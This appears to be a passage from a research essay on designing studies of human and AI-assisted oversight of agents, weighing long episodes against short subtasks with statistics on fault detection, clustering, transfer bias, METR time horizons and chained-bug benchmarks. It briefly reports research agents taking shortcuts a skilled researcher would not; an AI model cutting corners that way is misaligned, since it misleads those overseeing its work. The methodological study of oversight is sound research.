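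METR's best-known measurements have a related weakness. They estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's warning that automatic scoring tends to make the tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. Witkin's conclusion that the results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers seems too strong, but the warning matters for anyone who wants to use such tasks to study oversight.

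Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models continued to improve exponentially on some capabilities but remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

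In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The article doesn't reconcile the two statements, though a design might meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would want to use. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends in this kind of work will remain difficult to establish.

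In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This result bears more directly on oversight, because an AI critic also has to judge the quality of an argument. But it also weakens the case for long episodes, because someone can judge a philosophical argument in minutes, so a task can require judgement without being long. METR's gap between checkable work and judgement is a reason to include tasks that need judgement, but only some of those have to be long episodes.

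Judgements of whole pieces of work are also noisy. The maintainers in METR's March comparison rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had accepted. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, as Kirgis and colleagues note. Conference reviewers often know less about the question than the original authors do, so a shadow evaluation may be less noisy. But each paper in the study was graded by a single research team.

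### The chance of meeting a rare fault

If a fault occurs in a share *p* of long episodes, a team that grades *n* independent episodes will see it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the fault occurs in 10% of episodes, a team that grades 40 has about a 98.5% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). If the fault can't arise in short subtasks, a team that grades 800 of them will never see it.

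The count of 40 episodes is based on five hours of expert time for each. Kirgis and colleagues report that in-depth grading took days, which is why they studied only two papers. If each episode took two eight-hour days, 200 expert hours would cover only 12.

| Share of episodes with the fault | Seen at least once in 2 episodes | In 12 episodes | In 40 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 11% | 33% |
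| 5% | 10% | 46% | 87% |
| 10% | 19% | 72% | 98.5% |
| 20% | 36% | 93% | over 99.9% |

These are best cases, in which the expert always recognizes the fault. If the expert recognizes a 10% fault only half the time, the chance of finding it in 40 episodes falls from 98.5% to 87%. If the team instead had two experts grade each of 20 episodes, the chance would be 79%, even if the experts' misses were unrelated. New episodes are again a better use of the time than second opinions.

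Episodes also need to be varied. Suppose the fault depends entirely on the task, so that it appears in every episode of one task in ten and never in the others. A team that ran ten episodes of each of four tasks would still have 40 episodes, but only a 34% chance of seeing the fault (1 − 0.9⁴).

One well-documented case is enough to show that a fault exists, even if a sceptic would call a handful of cases anecdotes. Kirgis and colleagues published the expert reviews, and for the paper that has since become public they also released the agent's work and detailed logs, so other experts can check whether the faults are real.

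A few cases can also overturn an expectation. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict the results. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents dealt with every technical obstacle except one bug in the software around them. The collaborators' predictions about research judgement were better. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts a skilled researcher wouldn't.

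The sceptic has a stronger case about how common a fault is. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures in all five of their runs, including two pilots and a repeat of one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A fault present in half of all episodes would appear in all five runs only about 3% of the time, which suggests that these failures are very common. But the runs covered just two research questions, four used the same model, and the researchers named the failures after reading the records, so we can't use these runs to estimate what percentage of AI research in general has these failures.

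Even 40 independent episodes would give only a loose estimate. If 4 of them contained the fault, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 24% (a 95% confidence interval). If none did, it could still be as high as 7%. METR had a similar problem with its time horizons. Its January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks.

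Finding out which oversight method catches the fault is harder still, because only about 4 of the 40 episodes would contain it. If overseers caught it a quarter of the time without a critic and three-quarters of the time with one, the team would expect catches in 1 episode without the critic and 3 with it. More overseers could judge the same episodes without using further expert time, but their verdicts would still concern only four examples of the fault. Now that the team knows what to look for, it can write short subtasks that contain the fault, provided the fault can be reproduced outside a long episode. Otherwise, it will need more long episodes.

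## How much precision an hour of expert time buys

A team can spot a fairly common fault in a few dozen episodes, but it needs far more data to measure how much one oversight method improves on another. That measurement has chance error, which depends on which cases the team happened to grade and shrinks as the team grades more. Short subtasks reduce chance error but introduce transfer bias, which comes from the cases being short and doesn't shrink as the team grades more. The better choice depends on whether the reduction in chance error is larger than the transfer bias.

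### Chance error with 200 hours

Score an overseer's verdict as 1 if it matches the reference verdict and 0 if it doesn't. If the overseer's accuracy is *a*, the variance of these scores is s² = *a*(1 − *a*). At 70% accuracy that is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Averaging *n* independent cases divides the variance by *n*. If the team tests two methods on *n* separate cases each, the variances of the two averages add, and the standard error of the oversight effect is

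SE = √(2s²/*n*)

The standard error is roughly how far the measured effect typically lies from the effect the team would have found with unlimited cases of the same kind.

In the 200-hour example, the 40 episodes provide 20 for each method, so the standard error is √(0.42/20), or 14.5 percentage points. The 800 subtasks provide 400 for each method, which reduces the standard error to 3.2 points if the subtasks are independent.

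A study has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference (at the usual 5% level) when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 9 points for the 800 subtasks and 41 points for the 40 episodes. Few oversight methods could produce an effect of 41 points. The chat assistant in the QuALITY experiment raised accuracy by 28 points, and a study with 40 episodes would have only about a 50% chance of detecting even that effect.

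### When the subtasks come from the same episodes

The figure of 3.2 points is right only if each subtask provides separate information. Suppose the team instead cuts 20 subtasks from each of 40 episodes. If the agent wrote confusing code in one episode, most of the subtasks from that episode will be hard to judge, so the overseer's mistakes will tend to cluster in particular episodes.

The intraclass correlation *r* describes how alike the results within an episode are. Adding up *m* results from one episode gives *m* variances of s² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances (one for each ordered pair of results) of *r*s². Dividing by *m*² to get the variance of their average gives

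(s²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

Clustering therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 20 subtasks per episode and *r* = 0.2, the multiplier is 4.8 and the standard error rises from 3.2 to 7.1 points.

| Intraclass correlation | Standard error with 800 subtasks from 40 episodes | Equivalent number of independent subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 points | 800 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 points | 410 |
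| 0.2 | 7.1 points | 167 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 points | 76 |
| 1 | 14.5 points | 40 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 halves the effective number of subtasks. At a correlation of 1, the 800 subtasks are no more informative than 40.

The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and a team would have to estimate it from its own data. Results on agents' performance show how high such correlations can be. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeded half the time on each task in the mixed group, the correlation between attempts at the same task would be about 0.67. Six attempts at one task would then give about as much precision as 1.4 attempts at separate tasks. Different pieces of one episode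 are probably less alike than repeated attempts at one task, so 0.67 is likely too high for subtasks.

METR must account for clustering in its estimates, because its roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. In a March 2026 analysis, METR describes giving each task in a large family less weight. It calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing families at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and measuring how much the estimate changes. An oversight team could do the same with episodes in place of families. If it drew subtasks at random and ignored which episodes they came from, its intervals would be too narrow.

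A team can also reduce clustering by taking fewer pieces from more episodes. The drawback is that an expert has to learn what an episode is about before grading any part of it. If this takes *c*₁ hours per episode and each subtask then takes *c*₂ hours, the most efficient number of subtasks per episode is

*m* = √[(*c*₁/*c*₂) × (1 − *r*)/*r*]

If an expert needs an hour to become familiar with an episode and 15 minutes to grade each piece, and *r* is 0.2, the formula gives 4 pieces per episode. The 200 hours then cover 400 pieces from 100 episodes, with a standard error of 5.8 points. The standard error is 7.8 points with 20 pieces per episode and 7.2 with only one. Grading a few pieces from each of many episodes therefore uses the time better than either extreme, as long as the team can afford to run the agent that often.

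### How much transfer bias is too much

To compare the two kinds of study, we need a measure that includes both chance error and transfer bias. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between a study's result and the true oversight effect on long episodes:

Mean squared error = SE² + (transfer bias)²

The root mean squared error is in percentage points, which makes it easier to interpret than the mean squared error. Long episodes have no transfer bias by definition, although the episodes in a study may still differ from overseers' actual work.

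The 40 episodes have the lower error only if the squared transfer bias of the short subtasks exceeds the difference between the two squared standard errors. The bias must therefore be more than √(14.5² − 3.2²), or about 14 points, if the subtasks are independent, and more than about 13 points if they are clustered.

These thresholds are high. The critic in the earlier example had a transfer bias of only 7 points. With that bias, a study of 800 independent subtasks would have a root mean squared error of 7.7 points, compared with 14.5 for the study of 40 episodes. The subtask study would report a benefit of about 10 points instead of the true 3, but its estimate would still usually be closer than the episode study's.

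Long episodes are the better choice when the budget is large enough. Increasing expert time from 200 to 2,000 hours reduces their error from 14.5 to 4.6 points, but reduces the error from short subtasks only from 7.7 to 7.1, because almost all of that error is bias. With a bias of 7 points, long episodes become the better choice at a little over 800 hours. Mallen and Belrose found a similar pattern with the labels they used to train a model.

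Mean squared error can be misleading when the aim is to choose between methods. In the version of the example where the critic lowers accuracy on long episodes by 2 points, the transfer bias of 12 points is below the threshold of 14, so the short subtasks have the lower mean squared error. But they would lead the team to choose the harmful method more than 99% of the time, whereas the 40 episodes would lead it to choose the right one about 55% of the time, slightly better than chance.

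In the original version of the example, where the critic really helps by 3 points, the short subtasks identify the better method more than 99% of the time, compared with about 58% for the long episodes.

A reanalysis of METR's time horizons shows how an estimate can be precise and still wrong. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as known exactly, although it often comes from a few attempts or an estimate. When ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in these times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong forum post, the confidence intervals on the models' time horizons widened by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

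The trend held up better. The horizon doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out when they are compared. The post also notes that harder tasks may have attracted more skilled people, a bias that might not cancel. Similarly, task length in an oversight study could affect one method more than another, as with the search tool.

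### Testing both methods on the same work

The calculation so far assumes separate cases for each method, which wastes expert time. Reference verdicts can be reused, so one overseer can judge an episode without the critic and another can judge the same episode with it. All 40 episodes then count for both methods. Hard episodes lower accuracy under both methods, so some of the variation in difficulty cancels out when the methods are compared.

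If *ρ* is the correlation between the two methods' results on the same case, the standard error becomes

SE = √[2s²(1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

where *n* is now the total number of cases. With *ρ* = 0.4, the standard error for 40 episodes falls from 14.5 to 7.9 points without any more expert time.

The team can reduce it further by having several overseers judge each case under each method. This averages out differences between overseers but leaves the differences between cases. Let τ² be the variance of the true oversight effect from one case to another, *w* the remaining variance of the difference when one overseer judges under each method, and *k* the number of overseers per method. Then

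SE = √[(τ² + *w*/*k*)/*n*]

If the critic's true effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points, τ² is 0.04. With the other assumptions unchanged, *w* is 0.212. For simplicity, the table uses these values for both long episodes and independent short subtasks.

| Design | SE with 40 episodes | SE with 800 subtasks | Transfer bias above which episodes have the lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
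| Separate cases for each method | 14.5 points | 3.2 points | 14.1 points |
| Same cases, one overseer per method | 7.9 points | 1.8 points | 7.7 points |
| Same cases, five overseers per method | 4.5 points | 1.0 point | 4.4 points |

Short subtasks could easily tolerate a transfer bias of 7 points with separate cases, but long episodes are clearly better with five overseers per method, even though the number of expert hours is still 200.

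The extra precision takes more overseer time. If five overseers judge each of 40 episodes under each of two methods, that is 400 sessions, or 800 hours if each takes two hours. The team also needs enough people that no one judges the same episode twice and the results don't depend on a few unusually good or bad overseers. Even with unlimited overseers, the standard error could not fall below 3.2 points, because there would still be only 40 episodes.

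The threshold also depends on how long experts take to grade each episode. If each method again uses separate cases, cutting the grading time from five hours to one would let the team grade 200 episodes and lower the threshold from about 14 to 6 points. If grading took 16 hours, the team could grade only 12 episodes, and the threshold would rise to 26 points.

Researchers should test both methods on the same run, because two runs of the same task can turn out very differently. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested twelve agent setups, which combined three models, two kinds of surrounding software and two settings for output randomness. Each setup attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 runs. The highest and lowest of each setup's ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart.

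Turning the randomness setting to zero didn't make the results repeatable. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this partly to how the software that runs the models handles rounding and parallel calculations. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then tried different solutions. A standard deviation of 1.5 points between rounds of 500 tasks would become about 5 points in rounds of 40 similar tasks. A small study would therefore add a good deal of noise if it gave each oversight method its own runs.

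This randomness can also be useful, because a team could show overseers a successful and a failed run of the same task and test whether they can tell them apart. If the runs came from different tasks, it would be hard to know whether overseers had recognized bad work or merely a difficult task. One agent, based on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on its first attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so about 37% of tasks produced both successes and failures. The agents here were weaker than the best current ones, and the proportion of mixed results would probably differ for others.

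### A low failure rate on subtasks can be a high one on episodes

Suppose overseers miss a serious fault in 1% of short subtasks, and an episode consists of 20 such subtasks. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one in an episode is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If a miss in one subtask always comes with misses in the other 19, the chance is 1%. Whatever the correlation, it can't exceed 20 × 1% = 20%, provided that the short subtasks are representative of those in full episodes and every fault lies within a single subtask.

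This last condition is the weak point, because the limit of 20% says nothing about faults that lie between subtasks.

Grading more pieces helps less than one might expect. If overseers make no serious misses in 800 independent subtasks, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.37% per subtask. For an episode of 20 subtasks, the upper limit is 20 times as high, or 7.5%. If the team instead grades 40 whole episodes and finds no serious misses, the limit is 7.2%. Grading the 800 subtasks therefore gives no better guarantee about episodes than grading the 40 episodes, which also covers faults that lie between subtasks.

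The comparison gets worse for short subtasks when an episode has more parts. For a PaperBench paper, which has about 416 requirements, the limit would be more than 100%, which is no guarantee. A team could reduce the limit by assuming that misses are independent or tend to occur together, but it would need evidence from whole episodes to justify this.

METR makes a related distinction when deciding what counts as a long task. It would treat 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because people could work on them in parallel. Its typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

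### How many tasks agent comparisons have needed

Smaller effects take many more cases to detect. With separate cases for each method and accuracy near 70%, a study needs about 330 independent cases per method for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, and about 1,300 per method for a 5-point effect. With long episodes, even the 10-point effect would take around 3,300 expert hours.

Comparisons between agents provide some evidence about this, although they are about the agents' own success and don't involve overseers. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, took published results from four benchmarks and asked how many of the tasks were needed to reach the same conclusions about which agent was better. Huang replayed the results in many random orders, stopping at different points. A share of the tasks counted as enough if it met all of these conditions:

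- It wrongly preferred an agent in at most 5% of the cases where the full benchmark didn't prefer it.
- It failed to prefer an agent in at most 5% of the cases where the full benchmark did, not counting comparisons it left undecided.
- It reached a conclusion without covering the different groups of tasks in at most 5% of cases.
- It left at most 25% of comparisons undecided.

When even a one-task difference in the final score counted, the share needed varied enormously.

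| Benchmark | What agents do | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Operate apps by writing code | 15% |
| tau-bench | Use tools while dealing with a user | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real software | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Repair real software | More than 95% |

Too many comparisons on SWE-bench Lite remained undecided. A rule that requires strong evidence can have a low error rate simply because it leaves the difficult cases undecided. The benchmark needed fewer tasks when Huang counted one agent as better only if it led by at least 5 or 10 points.

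Each partial result only had to agree with the full AppWorld benchmark, so these results don't mean that AppWorld could have been 85% smaller without any loss. A sample containing every task would agree perfectly even if the benchmark itself were too small. Huang says the results don't apply to future tasks, so a team that wants to know how an oversight method will perform on new work needs more cases than this kind of replay suggests.

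Oversight studies also need to cover different groups. If one agent is better on the repositories (software projects) tested so far and another is better on the rest, stopping early gives the wrong answer. Similarly, 800 short subtasks from two kinds of work may be a worse guide than 200 from twenty kinds. Covering every kind of work is harder with only 40 episodes, so the team has to choose them deliberately.

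### Paying for a few second opinions

New cases usually add more information than second opinions, but a team that has every case graded only once has no way of knowing how often its experts are wrong.

Researchers who run a model only once on each task face a related problem. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task would have the same outcome, one run per task gives exactly the right score. But researchers who see only one run per task can't know that the other four would match it, so they have to report a wide confidence interval.

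With a budget of 1,100 runs, the researchers run each of the 880 tasks once and repeat a random sample of 220. If the repeated runs mostly agree, they can report a narrower confidence interval. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave narrower intervals on average than choosing runs at random, based on recorded results from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. The median reduction in width was 30.6%, with the same number of runs and the same 95% confidence level.

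The guarantee covers only the planned set of tasks and runs, not how a model would do on other tasks. It is also stated in number of runs rather than the time they take. The gain depends on repeated runs agreeing, so it would be much smaller with experts who disagree as often as those in GDPval.

Spending a fifth of the budget on repeats still makes sense for expert grading. With 800 gradings of short subtasks, the team could grade 640 subtasks once and have a second expert grade 160 of them again. With separate cases for each method, the standard error for the oversight effect would rise only from 3.2 to 3.6 points. If experts disagree on 10% of cases, the team could estimate that rate with a standard error of 2.4 points. If the experts' mistakes are independent, the team could then estimate how often they are wrong and correct for how much their mistakes shrink the measured effect.

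With long episodes, the same proportions give 32 episodes and 8 second opinions. The standard error for the oversight effect rises from 14.5 to 16.2 points. If experts disagree 10% of the time, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of nearly 11 points. So a team that grades only long episodes spends expert time on second opinions and still learns very little about how reliable its experts are.

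### The long end of METR's task suite

METR measures time horizons with a large collection of tasks, but few of them are long. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of those 31, and the rest were estimates.

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 became clearly more precise with the additional long tasks. Its time horizon was 4.8 hours (confidence interval 1.8 to 21 hours) under the old version and 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12 hours) under the new one. On a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling as an equal step, the interval shrank to about 60% of its previous width. If precision depended only on the number of long tasks, the square-root rule would predict about 67%. METR also changed the definitions and estimated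 lengths of some existing tasks, among other things, so this is only a rough check of the rule, but it suggests that the added long tasks account for much of the narrowing.

When a model can complete most of the tasks, a handful of them can determine the estimate. In its March 2026 analysis, METR removed the roughly 15% of tasks that were publicly available, and its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from five public tasks on which the model did especially well, all from RE-Bench, a collection of AI research problems. METR considered the choice of tasks its most important source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of statistical method.

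Results on short tasks also affected the estimate for long ones. METR fits a single curve that relates a task's length to the model's chance of success. When the analyst changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The added successes made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the predicted success on long tasks. A team that estimates oversight accuracy on long episodes from a curve fitted mostly to short subtasks could make the same error.

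The curve also assumes that each proportional increase in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026) relaxed this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using the same 228 tasks and results from 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly changed with length between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. If oversight followed a similar pattern, researchers comparing 2-minute and 30-minute subtasks might find no effect of length and wrongly conclude that length doesn't matter.

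By May 2026, models had become too capable for the collection. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that month, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. More attempts at those tasks would not have made them reliable, because none of the tasks would take a person more than 30 hours. The update by Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026 added longer tasks.

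## Whether agents' results on short stages predict their results on whole tasks

A team can't determine the size of the transfer bias through statistics, so we need cases where researchers measured the same thing on short and long work. The most direct comparisons are of agents' own performance, because researchers have tested the same agent on separate pieces of a task and on the whole task. This evidence bears only indirectly on overseers, because an agent may go wrong over many hours and produce work that anyone can see is bad. But if short results can't predict long ones for agents, whose work software can often grade with little effort, a team has less reason to assume that short results can predict long ones for overseers.

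### Multiplying the stages

Suppose a coding agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when researchers test them separately. If the successes are independent, the agent should complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A 41% success rate on the whole task would therefore not be evidence of a special weakness at long work, because having four chances to fail is enough to explain it. If the agent completed all four only 10% of the time, something else must have gone wrong.

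Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, use this example to propose a standard comparison. Researchers first divide a task into stages, each with its own test of success. They then start the agent at a checkpoint before each stage (a saved state in which the earlier stages are already complete) and measure how often it passes. If it passes stage *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, its predicted success on the whole task is the product baseline:

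*P*(expected) = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Next, the researchers run the same agent on the whole task without resets and record how often it succeeds. The horizon residual compares the two:

Horizon residual = ln[*P*(expected) / *P*(observed)]

In the example, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A residual of 0 means the prediction was right, 0.69 means the agent succeeded half as often as predicted, and 1.41 means it succeeded about a quarter as often. A negative residual means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because something it learned in an early stage helped it later.

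Researchers can also divide the residual between the stages. If *r*ᵢ is how often the agent passes stage *i* in full runs where it has passed every earlier stage, that stage contributes ln(*q*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ). Peng and colleagues suggest contributions of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 for the four repairs, which imply these success rates:

| Repair | Success from a checkpoint | Success in the full run | Contribution to the residual |
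|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 65% | 0.2 |
| Second | 80% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Third | 80% | 44% | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 80% | 72% | 0.1 |

The comparison helps separate three reasons agents fail more often at longer tasks. The first is error compounding, where the stages are no harder but more of them have to succeed. The product baseline accounts for this. The second is harder local work, where long tasks contain more difficult stages. The baseline accounts for this too, if researchers test the stages that occur in the long task rather than easier substitutes. The third is history dependence, where an agent's earlier work makes its later work harder, for example because it left faulty code behind or a long transcript distracts it. Researchers can test for this by resetting, shortening or repairing the history and seeing whether the agent improves.

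To predict success on whole tasks, researchers have to multiply stage success rates within each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose an agent passes every stage of half the tasks, and passes each stage of the other half 60% of the time. Its average stage success is 80%, which would predict 41% success on four-stage tasks. But its predicted success is 100% on the first half and 13% on the second, which averages 56%. Large differences between tasks are common. In METR's data, Drew Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas a standard model that treated the attempts as independent predicted about 60%.

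### How many full runs the residual needs

The residual is also hard to measure precisely. If researchers test stage *i* in *m*ᵢ independent trials and complete *m*₀ full runs, its variance is approximately

Σ(1 − *q*ᵢ)/(*m*ᵢ*q*ᵢ) + [1 − *P*(observed)]/[*m*₀*P*(observed)]

With 50 trials of each repair and 50 full runs, the four stages contribute 0.02 to the variance and the full runs contribute 0.18. The standard error is therefore about 0.45 nats, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.5 to 2.3. The agent might have done between 1.7 and 10 times worse than predicted.

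Researchers need many full runs to find out whether stage tests can replace them. More stage tests would hardly help, because 90% of the variance comes from the full runs. Even unlimited stage tests would reduce the standard error only to 0.42. With 20 full runs, there would also be a 12% chance of seeing no successes, which would leave the residual undefined. Peng and colleagues warn that the formula usually understates the uncertainty, because stage tests and full runs often share tasks. They recommend resampling whole tasks instead, which also requires many full runs.

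### What the residual leaves open

A positive residual doesn't identify a cause. In the example, the agent does worst at the third repair, but the cause may be a first repair that passed its own test and left out something the third needed.

Starting an agent from a checkpoint also changes more than its history. An agent instructed to update one part of a program doesn't have to work out what to do next, as it would in a full run. Four separate tests may also give it more time in total than one full run. A checkpoint built from a human programmer's solution may not fit with the agent's own, equally valid solution to an earlier stage. Two reasonable sets of checkpoints could even give residuals with opposite signs, and Peng and colleagues would then draw no firm conclusion.

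Grading errors compound as well. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of good work, the measured success rate on each repair falls from 80% to 76%, and the predicted rate for all four falls from 41% to 33%. Grading only the finished task, with the same error rate, would lower a true 41% to 39%. The agent would then seem to do better than predicted on the whole task, but only because of the grading errors.

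Peng and colleagues cite a study of very long software runs in which agents sometimes compressed their history partway through. None of the 71 runs with compression succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compression may have lost important information, or agents may have needed it mainly in runs that were already going badly. To find the cause, researchers have to change one thing at a time.

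Like METR, Peng and colleagues distinguish a task with many separate steps from one in which each step depends on the one before. They found no study that had carried out their whole procedure, but several had carried out parts of it.

### Agents that inherit their own mistakes

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 chains of real bugs, 304 in all, from 54 Python projects. The fixes within a chain touch overlapping code. Seven models attempted the bugs, each with three ways of managing a long conversation. In one condition, the agent started each bug with all the earlier ones correctly fixed. In another, it worked through the chain in order, keeping its own changes to the code but starting a new conversation for each bug.

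Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs from a correct starting state and 36.5% when they inherited their own changes. Nearly all the chains had three bugs, and averaging the seven models' results at each position shows where the difference arose:

| Bug in the chain | Starts from correct code | Inherits the agent's own changes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 56% |
| Second | 63% | 35% |
| Third | 65% | 22% |

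The later bugs were no harder in themselves, so this is good evidence of history dependence. The damage was more in the code than in the conversation, since success hardly changed, at 36.9%, when agents also kept their transcripts from earlier bugs. Among the agents that kept the full history of their work on each bug, 318 of 663 failures on the second and third bugs were on bugs that the same agent had fixed from a correct starting state. Some of these failures could be chance, since a second attempt at the same bug can turn out differently. Where Jin and colleagues could trace a failure to an earlier change in a particular file, the cause was usually an incomplete change and much less often an unnecessary one.

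Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0% when they inherited their own changes. Jin and colleagues don't calculate a horizon residual, but these figures imply a small one, about 0.16 nats. Simple compounding therefore explains most of the low success on whole chains, even though the agents did far worse on the later bugs.

This is because a chain counts as a success only if every fix passes, so once one fix fails, later damage can't change the result. Agents fixed the third bug about 22% of the time and completed the chain 17% of the time, so most of their successes on the third bug came in chains where they had also fixed the first two. Inherited mistakes mainly harmed chains that had already failed. The residual might be larger for longer chains, or without the researchers' filter, which kept only chains where a test model could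 fix more than half of the bugs when starting from correct code.

How well results on short stages predict results on whole tasks thus depends on what we want to predict. Multiplying the stage results gave a reasonable forecast of complete success, but 58.9% would have been a badly wrong forecast of how the agent would do on the third bug. An overseer who reviews an agent's work as it proceeds has to deal with those later failures too.

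*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop with bigger pieces of work. It divided the development of seven software projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes with a single purpose. Agents scored above 80% when they started each milestone from the project's official code, but at best 38.03% when they built on their own earlier work. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

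These scores give partial credit, so researchers can't multiply them as if they were success rates. They combine the share of required features that the agent added with the share of its changes that were improvements rather than new faults. No agent fully completed more than 13.37% of milestones in continuous work. The score averages results across milestones and doesn't require all of them to succeed, so simple compounding can't explain the fall. Agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate while breaking more and more of what already worked.

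### Small errors and long histories

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied history dependence in a much simpler setting. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total of the numbers as new words arrived. The models had all the information they needed and didn't have to plan. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best model in this experiment had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

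To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing more or fewer mistakes. Even when the history had no mistakes, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more mistakes. Larger models were no less affected, but Sinha and colleagues report that earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason before answering. Most current agents use such models, so this mechanism may matter less for them. However, an agent still has to build on faulty code, no matter how carefully it reasons.

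Sinha and colleagues also calculate how the number of steps a model can complete depends on its accuracy per step. If every step succeeds independently with probability *p* and the model never recovers from a mistake, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. They argue that small improvements on short tasks can therefore allow much longer ones. By the same formula, a small error in measuring accuracy on a short test can cause a large error in predicting success on a long task. If researchers measure 99% accuracy per step when the true figure is 98%, they will predict 37% success on a task of 100 steps, but the actual rate will be 13%.

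Longer tasks can also produce different kinds of failure. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by joining separate tasks. They collected more than 3,100 agent runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As the tasks grew, failures of planning and memory, such as forgetting an earlier constraint, became dominant. An AI judge labelled most of the failures, and the researchers compared its labels with human ones on only 40 runs. If the labels are broadly right, though, a study of short stages could miss the failures that matter most in long work, even if it measured the most common short-task failures precisely.

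### Short tests that do predict longer ones

Some researchers have had more success with short tests, even ones that reproduce no part of the longer task. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025), Brown, Du Toit and colleagues designed simple tests of abilities they expected long tasks to require, such as persistence and adaptability. Agents' scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench (a correlation of 1 would mean the scores lay exactly on a straight line). Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. Scores on one test that took only about ten steps correlated with scores on many others that took hundreds.

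These results are preliminary. The highest of several correlations is probably partly luck and may be weaker with new agents. Brown and colleagues also built a model to predict SWE-bench scores from the short tests. It predicted the scores correctly, but with large error bars.

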